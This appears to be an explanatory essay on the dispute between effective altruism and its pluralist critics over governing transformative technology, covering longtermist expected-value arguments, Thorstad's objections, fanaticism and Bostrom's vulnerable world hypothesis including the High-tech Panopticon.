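# Pluralist and top-down approaches to governing transformative technology, and the dispute between effective altruism and its critics

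## What the dispute is about

Transformative technology is technology that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The usual examples are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology, which could bring great benefits but could also kill very large numbers of people, by accident or on purpose. The dispute over governing them is about how much freedom, privacy and local control people should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. Some people who fear a catastrophe want governments and donors to put reducing this risk first, and a few would accept strong central control to do so. Pluralists answer that rights, democracy and diverse values limit what anyone may do in the name of safety. Many also argue that dispersed power is often safer as well as fairer.

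The pluralists have directed most of their criticism at effective altruism, the movement that did most to make reducing civilisation-ending risks a cause. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources.

### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential, so a catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends. People who worry about existential risk therefore have a reason to fear central power too, and both sides of the dispute appeal to that reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed, gave altruists a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which is to maximise the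 probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the academic field to the last two decades and trace its first wave to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. A large enough gain to some people can therefore outweigh a loss to others, and a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour. Most utilitarians also count the wellbeing of animals. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the most important one. Longtermists are similarly impartial about when people live. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so longtermists tend to care a great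 deal about preventing extinction. A longtermist need not be a utilitarian, though many are.

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, such as liberty, fairness and welfare, and that nobody can reduce them to one measure. They would say that a surveillance law that saves lives increases welfare but reduces liberty, and that there is no common unit for weighing the gain against the loss.

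Political pluralism is the view that many groups and institutions should share power and the decisions that go with it. The economist Glen Weyl gives working examples in *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022): the United States, where states and the national government divide power, and Belgium and Switzerland, which balance it between language groups. The opposite is top-down governance, in which one authority or a small group sets priorities and imposes them on everyone.

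### How effective altruism grew

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", an essay on the refugee crisis in East Bengal. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Anyone there ought to wade in, since muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's life. He drew from this case the general principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also argued, in a step people still dispute, that neither the victim's distance nor the number of other people who could help makes any moral difference. If so, well-off people have a duty to give far more to the distant poor than almost any of them do. Readers who think that family or compatriots have a stronger claim on them can agree that we should rescue the child but reject Singer's wider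 argument.

Singer's argument gave people a reason to donate but little help in choosing where. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill took up that problem, and in 2009 they founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, according to Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). The wider movement got its name from a vote. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), two months of polling and debate left 15 options, including the Effective Utilitarian Community and the Alliance for Rational Compassion, and voters chose the Centre for Effective Altruism.

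The rejected names partly reflect the movement's roots, but effective altruism is not the same as utilitarianism. A person can give a tenth of their income to the best charity they can find and otherwise live by ordinary loyalties. Most scholars nonetheless trace the movement's inspiration to utilitarianism, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), a study that draws on well over a hundred interviews.

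Early on, effective altruists worked mostly on global poverty. They ranked problems by importance (how much harm a problem does), tractability (whether more money would help) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). GiveWell, a charity evaluator set up by two former hedge-fund employees, looked for charities that improved the most lives per dollar and favoured cheap, proven measures such as mosquito nets. By its own count, GiveWell directed more than $140 million to charities in 2018. A 2026 post on Singer's newsletter, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, puts the total so far at $1.4 billion, with an expected 340,000 lives saved.

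Even here the calculations were less reliable than they looked. In 2012 Giving What We Can had to revise its estimate for deworming pills, one of its leading recommendations, after reviewers found serious errors in the figures behind it. Estimates about human extinction are harder to check because, unlike those for deworming, they can't be compared with trial results. One donor told Taillandier and colleagues that expected values in longtermist reasoning are "kind of like magic numbers".

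The same ranking method nevertheless drew many effective altruists towards preventing extinction. Engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI scored very high on importance and neglectedness, because the stakes were enormous and hardly anyone worked on them. Ord and MacAskill began to call this outlook "longtermism", and each wrote a popular book on it, *The Precipice* (2020) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna created the largest funder of this work, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up its grants to December 2021 and found $196 million for risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, though not all of the AI money concerned existential risk. In 2017 the foundation reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure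 philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Many effective altruists also took jobs at the AI companies, usually to work on safety.

AI has not replaced poverty as a cause within effective altruism. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, grants that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years. Robinson has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible, because a movement can change what it talks about, and where its most ambitious members work, faster than it changes its spending.

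Effective altruism grew steadily until 2022. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known example of "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job in order to donate the proceeds. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The scandal badly damaged the movement's reputation, and in 2026 the US government began to attack effective altruists by name. The movement has no leader or official spokesperson, so it is hard to identify its position on any disputed question, including who should control dangerous technology.

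### Two questions that people run together

Much of the dispute mixes up a question about values with a question about power. The first is whether what should count is total welfare or several values that cannot be added together. The second is whether decisions should be made by a central authority or by many separate centres of power.

Whether power should be centralized and whether several values should be pursued are separate questions. A constitutional court is a central authority that may protect several values, while a thousand independent charities may all pursue the same measure. History does suggest a loose link. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, discusses MacAskill's admiration for the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of great philosophical variety in ancient China, and adds that historians also call it the Warring States period.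 With no empire to impose one doctrine, many flourished, but war was also widespread. The essay does not claim that divided power necessarily produces diverse values, and other institutions can presumably sustain them too.

Real authors hold all four combinations of views. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention will devastate civilisation unless states accept far stronger policing and global governance. He weighs outcomes, asking whether the damage would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to such control, but says explicitly that this does not settle whether the control is desirable.

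Maxwell Tabarrok replied in 2022 with *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, posted on the movement's own discussion site, and reached the opposite conclusion with a similar kind of argument. Tabarrok calls political liberty good both as an end and as a means, but bases the case for it on risk, arguing that free and rapid research finds antidotes to dangerous inventions, while a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic danger.

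Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects utilitarianism in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), arguing that utilitarians might let happier AIs replace people. Yet Hendrycks also wants the US government to stop such beliefs from guiding AI development. This position fits the grid only roughly, because Hendrycks's preferred theory still counts wellbeing, but gives more weight to that of people's close connections, and because an elected national government is a much milder central authority than a world state.

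Weyl rejects both a single measure and a single authority. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), he attacks the idea that experts in formal methods should run most of policy, and counts effective altruism among its more extreme forms. In the later essay, he denies that any one collective, whether the nation state or "global humanity", should be central, and that any single rational logic can pick out the best social order. The second claim is more about ways of knowing than about basic values, but it still rules out a single measure.

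| | A central authority decides | Many centres decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overall outcomes count | Bostrom weighs global policing against the catastrophes it might prevent | Tabarrok defends liberty largely because it lowers risk |
| Other values count too | Hendrycks rejects utilitarianism but wants the government to step in | Weyl rejects both a single measure and a single centre |

Not all effective altruists belong in the top left. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill favours political experiment and cultural diversity, and likens the idea to John Stuart Mill's defence of individual liberty. Taillandier and colleagues found two opposed ideals of philanthropy inside the movement, one decentralised and hopeful about radical change, the other technocratic.

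### Who the critics are

The critics of effective altruism have little in common besides their opposition to it. Democratic theorists such as Cremer and Kemp object that a small group has defined existential risk by values that most people do not hold. Pluralist technologists such as Weyl object that experts choose the goals and methods out of public view and let the public judge only the results. Critics from the left hold that the movement serves the rich. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that it gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for the oligarchy they wanted to build. Nationalists, including senior figures in the Trump administration, complain that effective altruists put strangers and even shrimp before families, and that their caution about AI would let China take the lead. Accelerationists object to almost any restraint on a technology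 they expect to make everyone richer. Critics within AI safety share the movement's fear of catastrophe but do not trust it to prevent one. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement is too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

These critics also disagree about who should be in charge. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, calls for international action to halt or strictly regulate development. The investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, trusts markets and entrepreneurs. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms, wants affected communities to shape the technology and be free to refuse it. The comparison covers only one text per group, but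 it is enough to show that opponents of central control may want either a freer market or stronger checks on the market.

Some of the complaints contradict each other. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, accuses the movement's "doomsayers" of lobbying for government agencies with alarming powers over AI. Williams complains that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry to stop it.

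## The case for putting existential risk first

People who put existential risk first usually argue from the size of the future. Written history covers about 5,000 years, and Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion. If humanity lasts for even a small part of that time, most of the people who ever live will live after us. Extinction would prevent those lives. Defenders conclude that reducing the risk even slightly does more good than almost anything else a donor or government could pay for.

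### The argument step by step

The argument starts from longtermists' view that people matter equally whenever they live. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley claim in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that how much an event matters does not depend on when it happens. They extend Singer's point about distance to time. If a child's suffering counts no less because it happens in Bengal, it is hard to explain why it should count less because it happens in the year 2400.

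The next step is to estimate how many people could live in the future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider several scenarios. If ten billion people live on Earth each century for the million or so years that a mammalian species might last, the total is 10¹⁴ lives (a hundred trillion). Settling the solar system could raise it to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶. Because nobody knows which scenario is right, they average over them, and the largest scenarios dominate the average. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average, while a 50% chance that the future is empty only halves the average. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, which they consider low.

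Extinction would rule out every one of these scenarios. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticized the argument at length, opens *High risk, low reward* (2023) with Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries, but nobody would come after the second.

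Finally, the case depends on people alive now being able to change the odds of catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that over the next few centuries we will either act decisively or, in all likelihood, lose our long-term potential. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but the chance of a natural one, such as an asteroid impact, at one in ten thousand per century. By these figures, nearly all the danger comes from human activity, and Ord infers that people can also reduce it.

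### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned this reasoning into a short calculation. Suppose that Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and that each of them lives for a century. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose that someone lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability:

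10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

By Bostrom's estimate of the future population, a reduction in existential risk too small to detect is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. He considered the estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

Sums like this lead naturally to maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome". Bostrom meant it only for people pursuing the impartial good, so it doesn't apply to how parents treat their children. It works best if nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless. MacAskill expects many futures in between, so he now rejects it in *Beyond Existential Risk*.

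Bostrom's calculation leaves out the cost of reducing risk. Greaves and MacAskill tried to account for it by comparing three ways of reducing risk with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of how many future lives $100 would save or, for AI, the equivalent in value.

| Use of $100 | If the future holds 10²⁴ lives | If it holds 10¹⁸ | If it holds 10¹⁴ |
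|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligent AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If there will be 10²⁴ future lives, every intervention compared beats bed nets by a huge margin. With 10¹⁴, only AI safety does, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on AI. Experts they cite tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from it at 1% to 10%, and they assume 0.1% to be cautious. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Much of the later argument depends on this second figure, which is a guess.

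They also made these estimates when few people worked on AI safety. They claim only that the next dollar does the most good there, and are unsure whether it still would if the world spent a tenth of its income on the long-term future. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, similarly note that the standard case covers only a few risks and a few choices. In this sense, putting existential risk first is advice about where to add resources, and turning it into a principle for organising a whole society would take more argument.

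### What the calculation depends on

Bostrom counts each additional life as worth as much as the last. Someone who thinks a galaxy full of happy people is better than a happy Earth, but nowhere near a trillion times better, will get a much smaller total. He also treats a life that never begins as a loss. Many philosophers deny this because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and extinction is not worse for people who never exist. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some catastrophes would leave a large population behind. If a dictator used AI to make a regime permanent, the people living under it would certainly be worse off than they could have been. This answers the objection for lock-in of that kind, but not for extinction, which is the case Bostrom calculates.

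The argument depends just as much on treating future people equally. If we gave wellbeing 1% less weight for each year in the future, a life a thousand years from now would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today, and the distant future would hardly affect the total. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, but economists agree less. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

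Bostrom is also neutral about risk. He treats a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives as exactly as good as saving 10⁸ lives for certain. Ordinary caution doesn't obviously weaken his argument, because a cautious person has extra reason to insure against catastrophe. Risk neutrality causes problems when probabilities are very small, as discussed below.

The calculation also assumes that if we avoid this catastrophe, humanity will live out its full billion years. Something else might kill it off in the next century, or its population might shrink. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites demographers who expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. Geruso and Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. With 30 billion in place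 of 10¹⁶, Bostrom's gain falls from a hundred million lives to 300. Projections over such long periods are weak evidence, since a modest and lasting rise in birth rates would overturn them. But the 10¹⁶ figure is just the number of people a planet could feed multiplied by the number of years it will last, which isn't a forecast.

The case also depends on our ability to change the odds in the right direction. Greaves and MacAskill argue that although the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace, extinction is permanent, so changing its probability now has effects that never fade. They admit that well-meaning people can get the direction wrong. Someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and would have missed the importance of science. Experts today disagree about the direction even in simple cases. Ord thinks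 research into deflecting asteroids could be a mistake, because the same technology could push asteroids towards Earth.

### Reasons that do not depend on utilitarianism

Defenders of the priority say that a person can accept it without being a utilitarian. The simplest reason is that a catastrophe could kill everyone now alive. On the cautious guess above, $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kall all eight billion of us, that money saves 80,000 present people in expectation, at $12,500 each. This is about three times the cost of saving a life with nets, but less than rich countries pay per life saved through much of their safety spending. If the risk is 1%, at the bottom of the experts' range, the cost falls to $1,250, and AI safety saves lives for less than nets do, even counting only people alive today. Both figures depend on the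 guess about what $1 billion would achieve.

Other reasons concern the past. Ord argues that some ten thousand generations gave us our knowledge, institutions and culture, and that we owe it to them to pass these on. Thorstad mentions similar concerns among philosophers who do not reason from total welfare, such as that extinction would end every nation, culture and family and leave humanity's projects unfinished. A conservative or a communitarian could find these reasons more persuasive than any estimate of future population.

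Greaves and MacAskill argue more generally that when the stakes are very high, any plausible moral theory requires us to choose one of the best available options, provided that this takes fairly little personal sacrifice and doesn't cross a serious side constraint. A side constraint is a limit, such as a right, that people may not cross even to bring about more good. Most of us already think this way about emergencies such as war, when we expect people to give up luxuries and accept dangers that nobody could demand of them in peacetime. Greaves and MacAskill think the stakes for the long-term future are at least that high, and that giving money to one cause instead of another violates nobody's rights.

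They do not extend the argument to atrocities. They argue that even if the French Revolution led to a freer world in the long run, this would not justify the guillotine, partly because some moral constraints are close to absolute and partly because France could almost certainly have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The second reason is a claim about history, though, and a similar claim might not hold in some future case.

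These reasons make the priority attractive to more people, but they also make it weaker. A duty to our ancestors gives us a serious reason to protect humanity, which we would have to weigh against other serious reasons, including rights. That duty doesn't grow with the number of possible descendants. Only adding up the value of all future lives makes the priority strong enough to outweigh nearly everything else.

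### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts most of the argument's moral premises for the sake of discussion and attacks the sum itself. He assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that every century brings the same risk of extinction, r. This is a simple model that he takes from Ord. Let V be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives this century, gains v, and then faces the same prospect all over again, so

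V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Surviving it is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, our effort removes more of it, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only v, one extra century.

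The model gives a much smaller result for Bostrom's example. A billion people living for a century each make v equal to 10⁹ lives. At a risk of 20% per century, surviving this one is worth 5 × 10⁹ lives, so lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives, compared with the hundred million in the original calculation. The results differ because Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a change in the chance of surviving for the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that this change is much harder to bring about than it sounds. The average risk must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. Ord's figure for this century is about 90,000 times higher.

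More generous assumptions strengthen the case less than one might expect. Thorstad lets the value of each century grow with the square of the time elapsed, and finds that if the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth less than five times the value of the present century. At the same level of risk, an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century at once is worth five-ninths of the value of a century.

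None of this shows that reducing existential risk is a poor use of money, because fv can still be very large. Suppose that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, and that AI makes up half of all existential risk. Then f is 0.5%. With ten billion lives in a century, the gain is 50 million lives at $20 each, which is far cheaper than bed nets. Other interventions do badly by comparison. Thorstad calculates that a $250 billion programme to cut the risk from pandemics by 1% would cost between $250 and $3.1 million per year of life if total risk is 20%, while the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Whether the money should go to existential risk thus depends mostly on how far spending can reduce that risk, and nobody has good evidence about that.

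The objection does undermine the claim that existential risk outweighs almost everything else. In Thorstad's model, a policy that removed a tenth of this century's risk would justify sacrificing up to a tenth of this century's value. That could be a great deal, but it is limited, whereas Bostrom's calculation sets no limit in practice.

### The reply that we live in a time of perils

Most people who put existential risk first believe that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, and that risk will fall sharply if we survive it. Surviving this century would then be worth far more than v/r, the value if risk stayed constant, because it could lead to a very long safe period.

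Thorstad works out how much this helps. Let the danger last for N centuries at risk r, after which the risk drops to a lower level and the future is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first part is never more than fv. The second part is the increase in our chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The table shows the value of a 10% cut when r is 20%.

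| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

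To reach Bostrom's full figure, humanity would have to be extraordinarily safe. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to keep the risk below about one in 14 million per century. Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters alone is more than a thousand times higher, so our descendants would have to eliminate almost all of that risk as well as the risks they create themselves.

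Ord hopes that risk will fall as humanity becomes more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop of several orders of magnitude. He notes that several countries each hold at least 5% of the world's people, so even perfect unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by no more than twenty. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, whereas most of the feared risk comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease carried by spacecraft.

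*High risk, low reward* leaves open the possibility that advanced AI itself might end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the effective altruists' forum, emphasizes this possibility. It argues that the creation of superintelligence may be a test that humanity passes or fails only once, so it would be wrong to model it as a risk that returns every century. If we pass, a benign AI might protect us from other threats. I think this is the most plausible version of the reply, but it has a political drawback.

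One way AI could end the danger is by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Anyone who relies on this route has already taken a position on how far power should be centralised.

Defenders can also say that they don't need to be confident that risk will fall to near zero. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should give this outcome some real probability, and that even a low probability leaves the expected value enormous. Thorstad has conceded much of this, writing in a forum comment that, on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils is enough to make the value astronomical again.

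The case for putting existential risk first survives Thorstad's objection by relying on a future that is both unlikely and immense. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends with this century and that humanity then lives out Bostrom's billion years. Reducing the risk by his 10⁻⁸ would be worth about a million lives. If the chance is one in a million, the reduction is worth about a hundred lives, which is no longer astronomical. But if the future would contain 10²⁴ lives instead of 10¹⁶, the same one-in-a-million chance makes the reduction worth ten billion.

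### Tiny chances of vast gains

Many people distrust any argument with that structure. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Most of us think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours the gamble once the prize is large enough, and Greaves and MacAskill list this among the weakest points in their case.

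Fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something equally strange. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed, modest benefit. Each gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a far larger prize, so each trade looks good on its own. The series ends with a minuscule chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must refuse some step along the way, and so must hold that no increase in the prize could make up for some tiny loss of probability.

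Another response is to cap the total value there can be, so that no outcome is good enough to justify every sacrifice. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises two problems for this. First, what we should do today would depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, since their wellbeing would determine how close the universe already is to the cap. Second, if the universe already holds a great many beings, the small differences we can make would count almost exactly as they would without a cap.

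Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities are so small. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, a trip with about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls that fanatical. By their cautious estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. They calculate that a single donor's gift of $10,000 might lower the risk by only one in ten billion, and they accept that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that small.

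In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney compares a guaranteed near-term benefit with an attempt to help humanity survive the next thousand years, after which it might spread through space. He finds a robust case for the second option for people who simply maximise expected value. On some plausible views of the world, though, he concludes that its advantage depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

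The comparison with helmets uses the one-in-100,000 chance that the money averts a catastrophe, but leaves out the chance that humanity then settles the Milky Way. If that second chance is 0.01%, the combined chance of gaining the lives of a settled galaxy is one in a billion. A government that ignored such small chances could still have good reason to spend the $1 billion for the sake of people alive now and the next few generations, but it could no longer cite 10³² future lives as the reason or use them to outweigh the policy's costs.

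## The case for central control of dangerous technology

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what a society would have to do if a new invention let almost anyone kill millions. Most of the victims would be people alive at the time, so the question matters even to someone who gives the far future no weight.

### The urn of inventions

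Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. We cannot put a ball back, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

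Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of a grey ball that could have been black. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Before long, millions of people would each have been able to destroy a city, and some would have done it out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

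The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

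Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the damage would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic control. He expects that even people who distrust surveillance would accept far more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions.

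The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for the way the world works now. It has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way of making states cooperate when they think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

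### How an invention could devastate civilisation

The glass-and-battery bomb is only one kind of black ball. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which differ in who does the damage and why.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a nuclear bomb from household materials |
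| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive capability | "Safe first strike": whichever superpower attacks first can wipe out the other's nuclear forces |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | "Worse global warming": the climate warms by 15 or 20°C instead of three |
| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |

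Type 0 is less far-fetched than it sounds, because scientists have made mistakes of this sort. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded correctly that it would not. For the Castle Bravo test in 1954, their successors expected a yield of about six megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the yield and not the one about the atmosphere.

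Type 2a is the most relevant to AI companies. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent machines, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. Such a race could end in catastrophe even if every developer prefers that everyone slow down, because each has a reason not to slow down alone.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

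Civilisation could still survive if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom considers four ways of stabilising the world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing well enough to prevent attacks, and governing the world well enough to make states cooperate.

Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and Bostrom would count the resulting permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Selective restraint is more promising. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, people might discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers while improving the monitoring of disease outbreaks. If this works, defences are ready before the weapons they protect against, but it does not help against a weapon that has no good defence.

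Changing people's motives would do even less against weapons that anyone can make. If one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide, and halving that number would leave 4,000. We also don't know whether a given black ball would take one person, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation. In this example, halving the number of willing attackers would prevent disaster only if the number required were between 4,000 and 8,000. Bostrom suggests that such a halving would reduce this kind of risk by something like 5% or 10%.

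He concludes that to prevent attacks with easily made weapons, a state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack, because punishment afterwards would not deter people who do not mind dying. But domestic policing does little to stop a government that expects to gain by striking first, so the world would also need an institution that could make states disarm and accept inspections.

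Some technologies would require both monitoring of individuals and a global authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its people would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy. He adds that his hypothesis does not require the global authority to be democratic or even fully legitimate. One dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

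### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI identifies what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

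Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have, but he takes its feasibility seriously. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP, and the savings from lower crime might cover it.

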